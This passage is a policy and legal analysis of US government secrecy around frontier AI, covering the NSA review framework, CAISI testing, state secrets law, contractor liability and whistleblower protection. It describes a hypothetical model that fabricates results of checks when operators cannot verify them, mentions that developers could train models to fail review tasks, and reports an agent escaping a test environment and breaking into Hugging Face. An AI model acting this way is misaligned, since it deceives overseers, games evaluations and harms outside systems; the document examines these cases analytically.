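Nolan gives the fullest account of the framework, based on sources and other news reports. It covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks, but her source said it defines neither term clearly. Officials asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready to launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments that log all access, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, though it might mean government employees.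 If she is right, joining the framework could temporarily limit researchers' access to a model they had just built.

Models with published weights appear to fall outside the framework. This spares their developers a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. These developers also do not know whether they could volunteer a model for review, or what would happen if they did. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a September letter in which more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The groups argued that secrecy favors the largest developers while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says.

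That complaint seems fair, because a small developer has to decide whether to join before it knows the terms, while a large developer that has read the rules can plan a release around them. But the rules probably affect few small developers directly, because few build models strong enough to qualify.

### The trusted partners

Even less is known about the organizations that get models early. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 had access and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. Some may have gained access under arrangements older than the framework. Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership could be among the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

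The order gives some indication of whom it is meant to help. It directs CISA to make cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", available to operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Early access lets such organizations find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers can use the same model. It would also give a bank or software company a head start on its competitors, so being chosen as a partner has commercial value. On October 9, the Federation of American Scientists still found no established criteria for choosing partners and proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish some.

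### Testing at the Commerce Department

The government was already testing new models before the June order. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the new agreements allow testing in classified settings. Developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

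CAISI used to publish some of its findings. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to continue testing and to share its results inside the government. Officials could pause the reports by instructing federal employees, without classifying anything.

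Politicians from both parties objected. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces a letter in which Budd, a Republican, argued that published evaluations help other researchers and had made businesses aware of security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked why CAISI had lost two directors since April and had reportedly removed documents about its testing agreements.

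Khanna notes that during the pause, in July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. This may mean officials are more willing to publish the weaknesses of foreign models than those of American ones, though one example isn't enough to establish that.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists three other leaders: the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic. The Force has 120 days, until February 2027, to report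 on AI's risks and the government's role.

The Super Intelligence Force's early work has concerned accidents more than pre-release tests. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported on October 16 that the Force had told developers to report incidents. The next day, Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026). He cited a case in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing.

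Mandatory reporting would tell the government more about how models fail, but the public would learn more only if the rules also required publication.

The Force also coincided with a lighter approach to regulation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the June order's government reviews with a September 29 accord, also voluntary, in which six companies promised to adopt internal controls and outside audits.

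### Arguments over a secret test

The best reason to keep the test secret is that a good one contains working attacks. Publishing them would help criminals and show foreign governments which methods the NSA can recognize. Hickok criticizes the order but accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A columnist at Semafor says knowledge about cyber offense and defense is "something you'd want to keep private anyway", but suspects the government's process is too immature to contain much worth hiding.

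Publishing the tasks could also make the test results unreliable. If the tasks were online, a model's training data might include the solutions, and the model could score well without being able to break into an unfamiliar network. A developer that wanted to avoid designation could train its model to fail those particular tasks.

These are good arguments for hiding the tasks, but much weaker ones for hiding the time limits, the appeal process or the criteria for trusted partners. De Mooy notes that the government has long published export thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its assessment methods classified. She would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, along with yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided.

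A threshold for hacking ability is harder to state than the length of an encryption key. Training compute is easy to measure, but De Mooy concedes that it works only as a first screen, because later training can make a model more capable without pushing it over a compute threshold. A public threshold would probably have to be a description, such as the ability to break into a defended corporate network without human help. The NSA would still have to interpret it, but developers would know more than they do now.

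The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same NSA director sets the standard and applies it, leaving nobody to catch the agency's mistakes. It recommends an outside check by federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and suitable staff. This would take time and money but would not require publication. The centers do not depend on developers for funding, but they work under contracts with the Pentagon, which includes the NSA.

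Some critics reject the whole arrangement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, said the country cannot have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that outsiders will not know the criteria, the partners or the reasoning behind any result. In Nolan's article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calls the framework a "de facto licensing regime", and Representative Lori Trahan argues that a civilian agency should do the work in public view. Publishing the framework would not satisfy both, because Thierer wants less regulation and Trahan wants more. No public evidence shows that officials have favored a particular company, but a company they treated unfairly would struggle to prove it without knowing the criteria.

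### What the developer may publish

The imaginary developer wants to publish its finding that its model can break into a simulated corporate network. Suppose the developer has also submitted the model to the NSA, which tested it and designated it a covered frontier model.

The company can probably publish its own result. The order doesn't address what developers say about their own tests, and the result still fails the ownership-or-control test. However, the framework's unpublished terms might require participants to stay silent, and the duties that come with the company's facility clearance could delay publication. It would be safer to publish before submitting the model, while no one at the company has seen the government's test.

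The company almost certainly cannot publish the government's result without permission if that result is classified, as the output of a classified benchmark probably would be. Even the company's own testers, who found the problem, might not be cleared to see the details. If CAISI ran an unclassified evaluation instead, the company could release what the testing agreement allowed.

The order does not specify whether a model's designation is itself classified. Officials could argue that disclosing designations would reveal the threshold, because outsiders could compare the public test scores of designated and undesignated models to estimate where it lies. But under the order, covered models are expected to reach rural hospitals and community banks, whose staff mostly lack clearances, and it would be hard to give them a model while keeping its designation classified. A contractual promise of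 silence is therefore more likely than classification to prevent disclosure.

In July, Google announced that it had given the government early access to one of its cyber models, as Forlini reports. A company may well want to advertise that its model has been through a government review. It has less reason to announce that the NSA considers the model unusually good at breaking into networks, which is what its customers and their security teams would most need to know.

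## State secrets and lawsuits over harm from military AI

Someone harmed by a model could sue to learn what the developer and the government have not published. A judge can order a company to hand over test results and emails, and its engineers to testify. The state secrets privilege lets the government block such evidence when disclosure would endanger national security, even if the lawsuit is between private parties. A separate rule, the government contractor defense, protects some companies that built what the government told them to build. Together, the privilege and the defense would probably defeat most claims over a frontier model's mistakes on a classified network, though not claims over the same mistakes in a commercial product.

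### The privilege and the accident report

In October 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia. The widows of three civilian observers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force would not show it even to the judge, and the widows won in the lower courts. The Supreme Court reversed those rulings in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) and set the rules that courts still use for state secrets claims.

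Only the government can claim or waive the privilege. The head of the responsible department must claim it formally, after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should probe, but no amount of need defeats the claim once the judge is satisfied that secrets are at stake. If the circumstances alone establish the danger, the judge should not insist on reading the document, even in private. The Court thought the widows' need was weak because the Air Force had offered to let the three surviving crew members testify about unclassified matters.

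The justices never read the report. The Air Force declassified it in the 1990s, and a daughter of one of the dead observers found it in 2000. It described no secret equipment, but it revealed that the Air Force had not made engine changes that its own orders required to prevent fires. The families tried to reopen the case, but a federal appeals court refused in 2005, partly because the government's original secrecy claim could have been meant to protect technical details of the B-29. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher argues that the Supreme Court could have had a judge check the report privately, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *In the Name of National Security*.

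In 2009, after critics accused officials of using the state secrets privilege to hide embarrassing or unlawful conduct, the Justice Department promised to invoke it only to protect against "genuine and significant harm" (Congressional Research Service, 2011). The department supplemented this policy in 2022. Because the policy is internal, a later attorney general can change it.

### What happens to the case

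A valid assertion of the state secrets privilege can have three results. The judge may exclude the evidence and let the case continue. The judge may dismiss the plaintiff's claim, either because the plaintiff cannot prove it without the secret or because secret and ordinary facts are too entangled to hold a trial without risking disclosure. Or the privilege may exclude evidence the defendant needs for a valid defense, and most courts that have considered this would then dismiss the claim too.

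The *Totten* bar, named after an 1875 case about a Civil War spy's pay, is a different rule. It stops a court from hearing a case at all when its subject is itself a state secret, such as a secret espionage contract. In *General Dynamics Corporation v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft. The Navy wanted back $1.35 billion it had paid, and General Dynamics wanted to restore a $1.2 billion award. The Court could not decide who was at fault without exposing secrets, so it granted neither claim. An AI developer and the Pentagon could end up in the same position in a dispute over a classified deployment.

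The *Totten* bar should matter less to an injured outsider who has made no secret agreement, because it rests largely on the idea that people who make such agreements know a court may not enforce them. But the government reads the bar more broadly, citing a case in which the Supreme Court dismissed an environmental claim because the Navy could neither confirm nor deny a central fact.

Three more recent cases indicate how far courts will go. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men sued a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it had planned the CIA flights that carried them to be tortured. The government intervened, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed the case by six votes to five before the company had answered the complaint. Much of the story was public, but the majority thought any trial would risk exposing secrets.

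In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a Guantanamo detainee wanted two former CIA contractors to give evidence about a secret prison in Poland. Journalists and a European court had already described the prison, but the Supreme Court still upheld the state secrets privilege because confirmation from the contractors would amount to confirmation from the CIA. Howe, in *Fractured majority allows government to withhold information on torture*, suggested that the ruling could make the privilege easier to use. The same reasoning could prevent an AI developer's engineers from testifying that the military used their model, even if reporters had already revealed it.

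The third case, *FBI v. Fazaga*, leaves open what the government must show to have claims dismissed because it needs secrets to defend itself. Three Muslim men in California said the FBI had sent an informant to spy on them because of their religion. The Ninth Circuit's *Yassir Fazaga v. FBI* (2024) held that a judge could not dismiss their claims on that ground without first examining the secret evidence privately and finding that the defense would actually win. Solicitor General Sauer argued in *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* that a good-faith defense was enough, and that deciding the merits with secret evidence would itself endanger security. In April 2026, after the informant had taken back his story, the Supreme Court vacated the decision and sent the case back without deciding the question.

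The Ninth Circuit says dismissals under the state secrets privilege should be rare. But the law professor Robert Chesney told the same court in a brief that invoking the privilege often led to dismissal (Chesney (2007)). Both may be right if the government seldom invokes the privilege but often wins dismissal when it does.

### Suits against companies that supplied the military

No reported court decision appears to concern harm from a frontier model on a classified network. The 2026 lawsuits over Anthropic's exclusion were about government purchasing, not injury. The closest precedents involve older automated weapons.

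In 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. The ship carried Phalanx, a gun system that can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. Sailors' families sued Phalanx's maker, General Dynamics, for defective design and manufacture. The government intervened, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the suit's dismissal in *Bareford v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1992).

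The families had gathered 2,500 pages of material that they said was public, including statements from the ship's former captain and two former General Dynamics employees. The court agreed that this might persuade a jury that the company had done something wrong. But to prove a defect, the families had to establish what Phalanx was supposed to do in that particular attack and why it failed. Evidence of its general performance limits was not enough, and the detailed design and test data were secret. The court added that it would have dismissed the case even if the public evidence had been sufficient, because witnesses might reveal secrets under cross-examination. The families did receive compensation from Iraq, which had paid more than $27 million for the deaths.

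*Koohi v. United States* (1992) is even closer to a case about AI targeting. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, which used the computerized Aegis combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down. The Ninth Circuit rejected claims by the victims' families against the system's makers without relying on state secrets. It held that nobody owes a duty of care to the people against whom the military directs force in combat, and that claims against the makers would undermine that rule.

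In *Crater Corp. v. Lucent Techs., Inc.* (Federal Circuit, 2005), Crater, a small company, accused Lucent of taking its confidential design for an underwater fiber-optic connector. The connector itself was not a state secret, but the government said that any government use of it was. After reviewing about 26,000 documents, the government concluded that it could not safely satisfy any of Crater's requests. The trial judge dismissed the case. The Federal Circuit accepted the state secrets privilege claim but reversed the dismissal, because the judge should first have decided whether Crater had any trade secrets or a contract.

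In *Crater Corp. v. Lucent Technologies, Inc*, Judge Newman warned that Crater might be unable to overcome the remaining obstacles. In January 2008 a judge ruled for Lucent on the trade secret claims, leaving two contract claims (Schulz (2008), *Trade Secret Claims Against Lucent Ousted*). Crater lost another appeal in 2009, almost 11 years after it sued.

A general-purpose AI model is more like Crater's connector than Phalanx, because anyone can buy the model and the secret is what the government does with it. The 2005 Crater ruling suggests that a judge should settle as many ordinary facts as possible before asking whether the secret makes the case impossible to try.

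### The government contractor defense

The contractor defense comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot drowned after his helicopter crashed. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court held that state law could not hold a company liable for a design the government had chosen. A contractor has this defense if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about the dangers.

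The Supreme Court stressed the limits of this defense in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A Taliban operative working for the contractor Fluor had built a bomb at an American base in Afghanistan and injured a soldier, Winston Hencely. The Court voted six to three to let Hencely sue Fluor, because the Army had not authorized the poor supervision he complained about. It repeated that the *Boyle* defense generally does not cover stock products, or features that the government's specifications did not address. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the maker can be liable for leaving out a safety feature.

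*Hencely* also rejected a rule that barred nearly all injury claims against contractors working under military command in combat. Claims that challenge the military's own decisions may still fail. It is unclear how much of *Koohi* survives, but a family suing an AI developer would now argue that the company's training mistakes were not military decisions. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that contractors would reconsider their risks and prices.

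### A misidentified target

Suppose a military analyst uses the imaginary developer's model on a classified network to review drone images. The model labels a water truck in hazy images as a mobile missile launcher. A commander orders a strike, which kills the American aid worker driving the truck. Her family can't realistically sue the government, because the law that permits negligence suits against it excludes claims arising in foreign countries. After a newspaper reports that the model was involved, the family sues the developer in California for negligence and supplying a defective product.

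| What the family must prove | Evidence it needs | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The military used this model in the strike | Network records, or a witness who knows | The government may refuse to confirm or deny it |
| The model was defective, or the developer was careless | The images, the model's instructions, test results and details of any military fine-tuning | The privilege, as in *Bareford*, or the contractor defense if the Pentagon dictated the faulty feature |
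| The error caused the death | What the analyst and commander knew, and why they attacked | The privilege, which would be strongest here |
| The family suffered a loss | Ordinary personal and financial records | None |

The family may fail at the first step. The newspaper story probably would not be enough, because after *Zubaydah* the government could stop the developer's staff from confirming it. The developer might not know whether the story is true anyway, since it may have no access to the network's logs.

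If the government admitted using the model, the family could test the commercial version on similar images. That would give them better evidence than the *Stark* families had, who could not get a Phalanx to test. But the classified copy might have different instructions, filters or fine-tuning, and the government could object to any question about them. The family would then have little evidence about the copy that made the mistake.

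Causation would be the hardest element to prove. The commander may have had other intelligence pointing to the truck, or may have ignored a warning that the label was uncertain. Either possibility affects whether the developer is to blame, so a court would have to examine the military's sources and its rules for using force.

The contractor defense depends on what the Pentagon ordered. An unmodified commercial model is a stock product, so the defense would normally fail. It would probably also fail if the contract required the model to find a certain percentage of launchers but left the method to the developer, as in the air-conditioner example. The defense would be much stronger if the Pentagon had told the developer to lower the model's threshold for reporting a launcher, accepting more false alarms, and that setting had caused the mistake. The developer would still need to prove that it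 had warned the Pentagon about the danger. The defense therefore encourages developers to disclose a model's faults to the Pentagon, but not to the public.

The two doctrines reinforce each other if the threshold setting is classified. The developer cannot show the setting to a jury, so the government can argue that the privilege has deprived the company of a valid defense. The Solicitor General's view is that the judge should then dismiss the claim. Under the vacated *Fazaga* decision, the judge would first read the specification, the test results and the warnings, and would dismiss the claim only if they proved the defense.

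Under the government's rule, a developer that had ignored the specification or hidden a fault might escape liability because nobody checked. Judges following the *Fazaga* approach would catch some of those cases, though the family could not see or answer the evidence they relied on. The *Fazaga* approach seems better, since judges already read classified statements when they decide whether the privilege applies.

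The developer also depends on the government's help because it cannot claim the privilege itself. If officials chose not to intervene, the developer might have to defend the case while its cleared employees remained forbidden to discuss the facts. A company on bad terms with the Pentagon could hardly count on prompt intervention.

### Public-records requests

The family could also ask the Pentagon for its investigation report under the Freedom of Information Act. The Pentagon could withhold properly classified records under Exemption 1, and trade secrets and confidential commercial information under Exemption 4. Exemption 4 would cover many test results that a developer had given the government in confidence. The Pentagon must release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material, but it may refuse even to say whether it has a report if the answer would reveal a secret.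 The act applies only to government records, so the family could not use it to get the developer's own files.

### The same flaw at a mine

In another hypothetical case, a mining company uses the commercial version of the model to check drone images before blasting. In haze, the model labels an occupied water truck as fixed equipment, and the blast kills the driver. His family sues the developer.

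Most of these obstacles are absent in the mine's case. The mine's records show which model it used and the model's output. Experts can test the same version on the same images, and the mine's staff can explain why they trusted the result. The contractor defense does not apply, because the government ordered nothing for the mine. The developer might still blame the mine for relying on the model, or point to warnings in the terms of service, but these are ordinary defenses that a jury can assess.

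The privilege could still prevent the driver's family from winning punitive damages, which usually require proof that the company knowingly ignored a risk. Suppose the developer's cleared staff had learned about the flaw a year earlier from the military's report on the strike. The family would want that report to prove that the company knew of the danger and failed to warn its customers, but the government could intervene and withhold it. The family could probably still win the case with other evidence of carelessness.

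Even questions about the report could hint at its contents. If the government objected only to questions about one test while an engineer freely described the rest, listeners could guess that the military had found something. The Fifth Circuit gave a similar reason for dismissing *Bareford*, citing a libel case about the Navy's secret work with dolphins. In the AI case, a judge could reduce the risk by barring all questions about government customers and letting the rest of the trial go ahead.

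The developer might reply that its secrecy duties prevented it from warning the mine. *Boyle* partly supports this argument, because state law yields when it requires the opposite of what a government contract requires. But the developer could probably have obeyed both by telling customers not to use the model in haze, or by withdrawing the feature, without mentioning the strike.

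## How defense secrecy reaches commercial and safety research

In the mining example, the developer's cleared staff knew about a flaw in a product that their colleagues were still selling. Defense secrecy can affect commercial and safety research in this way even if no official classifies the commercial model. It can spread through people, shared weights, combinations of public facts, common security rules and the fear of losing contracts. Good historical evidence shows that government secrecy has hidden weaknesses in commercial products. The evidence on frontier AI is thinner, and for some of these channels we have only reasoning from the rules.

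### Staff who move between projects

A cleared engineer who returns to the commercial team cannot tell her colleagues what she learned on the Navy contract. Keeping her off related work protects the secret, but the team loses an expert. It also further divides a team that export rules may already have split by nationality.

This follows from the rules, but the size of the effect is guesswork. Sixty cleared people in a company of 2,000 may make little difference, but they would matter more if they included most of its specialists in deceptive model behavior.

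Cryptography provides a documented case of defense secrecy reaching commercial research. In the 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks used for decades. Its designers had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to break ciphers by comparing how small changes to the input alter the output. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the technique secret. Academic cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed in 1994 that his team had known about it by 1974. DES resisted the attack because IBM had designed it to. In the meantime, other designers built ciphers without knowing about the attack, and Biham and Shamir broke several of them.

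### A flaw in both versions

If the classified and commercial versions of a model have the same weights, a fault in one is often a fault in the other. The government has faced this problem with ordinary software. The NSA found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a hacking tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. The Washington Post reported that the agency used the tool for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable unpatched computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

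Officials use an interagency procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a software maker about such a flaw. Its 2017 charter generally favors disclosure, but the charter was written for software flaws, and it is unclear whether it covers a model's tendency to deceive people.

The NSA kept the Windows flaw secret to keep using it. The Navy would more likely hide a model's fault to stop an enemy from exploiting it, and that reason would weaken once the Navy had installed a fix. The history of secrecy about software flaws makes similar secrecy about AI credible, but extending that history to frontier models is still an inference.

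### Combinations of public facts

An agency's classification guide lists which facts about a program are secret and at what level. It can also cover combinations of individually harmless facts. Suppose the public knows which version of the developer's model the Navy uses to review sonar recordings, and the developer's safety report then gives that version's error rate on long numerical files. An enemy might combine these facts to learn how often the Navy's system misses something.

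A security reviewer might ask the company to remove the error rate from its report. The company could reasonably object that it measured the rate on its own model with its own money. The Navy would have a stronger case for telling the company not to confirm which version the Navy uses, and the public would lose less. Obama's order clearly allows officials to classify combinations of facts, but its effect on AI safety reports is only a plausible inference.

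### Shared buildings and code

Leading developers already have some of the physical barriers of a defense contractor. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the Superintelligence Lab's building. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff for risks.

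These measures are weak evidence that defense contracts spread secrecy, because the companies adopted them to guard against foreign spies. But contracts could make them compulsory and harder to relax. If the Pentagon's planned security framework under section 1513 covers the code behind a commercial model, a developer may find it cheaper to apply one strict standard everywhere than to run two systems. A safety researcher with no connection to the Navy might then need permission to read the training code. This too is inference, because the Pentagon has not published the framework.

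### Silence to protect contracts

A developer may also avoid embarrassing a customer that can cancel its contracts. Executive Order 14438, which President Trump issued on November 20, 2026, gave contractors a new reason for caution. Its aim is "preventing and prohibiting uncoordinated disclosures" in response to congressional requests, as quoted in Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026).

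Trump's order requires federal contractors to immediately tell the White House and their contracting agency about any congressional request concerning their communications or work with the executive branch. If the White House or the agency considers any of those communications protected by executive privilege, the president's right to keep some deliberations confidential, contractors must follow instructions to withhold them. If a company disobeys, agencies must consider canceling its contracts or barring it from new ones. The order also covers subcontractors. AP's *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026) reports that it affects tens of thousands of businesses.

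Suppose a House committee asks the imaginary developer whether its commercial model deceives users and whether the Navy has reported the same problem. On its face, the order applies only to the second question. But National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* points out that the order defines none of its terms, so a cautious lawyer might report both questions. The article adds that the order does not make a contractor's business records privileged or excuse the contractor from obeying a subpoena. The developer could therefore still hand over its own commercial test results, though perhaps later and less willingly.

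The White House presents the order as protection against congressional overreach. Representative Jamie Raskin called the order "totally unprecedented and blatantly unlawful", according to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress*. The dispute may soon reach AI companies. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, and have promised oversight of AI companies, among other topics, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

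The pressure on contractors is well documented, but it doesn't prove that a developer has softened a safety report. Some evidence points the other way. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, a Pentagon supplier, admitted on July 21 that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI also disclosed that it had deliberately left safeguards off. Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days earlier, so OpenAI could hardly have hidden it for long. Neither the test nor the target was classified, so the case is weak evidence of how open a developer would be about a failure on a military network.

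### What has changed in publication

The clearest omission from a developer's public safety reports concerns nuclear weapons. Anthropic relied on tests by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in its 2025 system card for Claude 4, the safety report published with the model, and said there that it does not publish the results. Readers had to trust the agency and the company, though few would want a published guide to the nuclear weapons information the model could provide. In June 2026, officials also told the Commerce Department's testing center to pause the government's own reports.

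Changes in broader measures of openness are hard to attribute to defense work. In Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the index had added new questions, and competition also gives companies a strong reason to publish less. To isolate the effect of defense work, a researcher would have to compare similar teams before and after they took classified contracts.

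Secrecy also restricted American civilian research on laser fusion, in which researchers use lasers to compress a tiny fuel pellet and release energy. Some of the physics overlaps with that of hydrogen bombs, and the US government kept much of the work on pellet design secret until the Energy Department lifted most of the restrictions in 1993. Before then, scientists in Japan and Europe published on some of the same ideas, and US secrecy limited American civilian researchers more than their foreign competitors. Like the wartime patent orders, this example shows that secrecy can hold back civilian work, but not how much it would affect AI.

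### A model that deceives its operators

The imaginary developer already knew that its commercial model sometimes reports checks it has not run, and assumed this was a simple error. A cleared engineer now examines the model's records on the Navy's classified network. The model ran the checks when operators could open the original sonar files. When they could not, it sometimes wrote in its working text that the files were unavailable to them and then invented a result. The pattern looks like deception, and the Navy's copy has the same weights as the commercial version.

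The sonar data is secret, but it is less clear whether the model's general tendency is secret too. The engineer found it while working for the Navy, so officials could argue that she produced the finding for the government. They could classify it if disclosure would damage national security. Until they decide, she must protect the finding if she believes it may need to be classified.

| Person or body | What the engineer may tell them |
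|---|---|
| Cleared colleagues on the Navy contract | The full finding, if they need it for their work |
| The Navy officials in charge of the project | The full finding, through a secure channel |
| Cleared colleagues on the intelligence contract | Nothing, unless the Navy agrees that they need to know |
| The company's uncleared safety team | Only a version the Navy has approved for release |
| The Pentagon's inspector general | The full finding, through a secure channel |
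| Congress | The full finding, but only to authorized recipients through a secure channel |
| Customers, state regulators and journalists | Only the approved version |

The intelligence contract is a particular worry, because the same model may be deceiving analysts there too.

The engineer's best option is to ask the Navy to approve one general sentence, such as "The model may misreport its work when users cannot check it." The safety team would learn what to fix without the sentence mentioning sonar or the Navy. Intelligence agencies often do something similar when they prepare a less secret version of a report so that more people can use it. The Navy might still refuse if it feared that an enemy could use the warning against its system.

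The uncleared team can probably find the flaw independently, but the company must not steer them toward it. Telling the team to compare tasks that users can check with tasks that users can't would reveal the secret. The safest arrangement is a standard set of honesty tests, written before the Navy deployment and run on every new model. If the company wrote such a test a week after the engineer's discovery, it would struggle to show that the team had found the flaw independently.

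Researchers rediscover secret ideas, but the delay varies. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974. American academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977, and Britain acknowledged the earlier work only in 1997. Differential cryptanalysis stayed out of the open literature for about 16 years. A fault in a popular AI model might surface sooner because anyone can test the model, but ordinary tests may miss one that appears only in long tasks whose results users cannot check.

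The public safety report can probably mention the flaw if the uncleared team finds it independently. Otherwise the company needs the Navy's approval. Until then, the company should not claim that the model shows no sign of deception, because the cleared executives who approve the report would know that is false. They could limit the report to "unclassified tests of the commercial version", which would be accurate but would give customers little warning.

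### Whistleblower protection

An engineer who thinks the Navy or her employer is ignoring the danger has some legal protection. Under 10 U.S.C. 4701, a Pentagon contractor may not punish an employee for telling Congress or an inspector general about problems such as gross mismanagement of a contract, a violation of law related to the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Another statute covers contractors for most civilian agencies. According to National Law Review, no employment agreement can waive these rights, and an employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain and can later ask for a jury trial.

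The protection has several gaps:

- A fault that endangers a naval mission may not count as a danger to public health or safety.
- The Pentagon's contracting rules say that the statute gives employees no new right to disclose classified information.
- The contractor statutes do not apply to the intelligence agencies. The developer's 20 employees on the intelligence contract would have to rely on a different law, which protects reports to inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees but leaves enforcement to the executive branch.
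- Officials can end a career by withdrawing a clearance. Other rules forbid them to do so as punishment for a lawful report, but since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) courts have been reluctant to review clearance decisions.

Employers also have a narrow defense if a legally authorized official ordered them to act against the employee. According to National Law Review, no court has decided whether an instruction under Executive Order 14438 could qualify. The order does not change the whistleblower statutes, but a manager might wrongly think it requires employees to get permission before speaking to Congress.

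A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect employees across the AI industry, whether or not their company has a government contract. Commercial secrecy agreements alone can silence people. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

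The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal an advanced model, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Such dangers include those to national security, which the contractor statute omits. Whistleblowers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double the lost pay.

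The bill would help an engineer with a security clearance less than one without. It protects only a "lawful act" and does not mention classified information, so she would still have to disclose it through an authorized channel. The bill restricts only employers, defined as those who pay her for her work, so it would not stop a Navy official from withdrawing her clearance.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, also criticize the bill's words "failure to appropriately respond", because an employer could cite almost any response as a defense. In the Navy case, the developer might say that it asked for permission to warn customers and could do nothing more after being refused. Gitau and colleagues add that the bill may not protect outside testers and does not protect public disclosure, even when official channels have failed.

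In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense act. Grassley also tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in September, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The defense act was also unfinished in mid-November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain.

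### State disclosure laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to publish a report whenever they release such a model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law lets a company remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A reader might learn that a passage was removed for national security reasons, but the company could say less if that explanation would itself reveal a secret.

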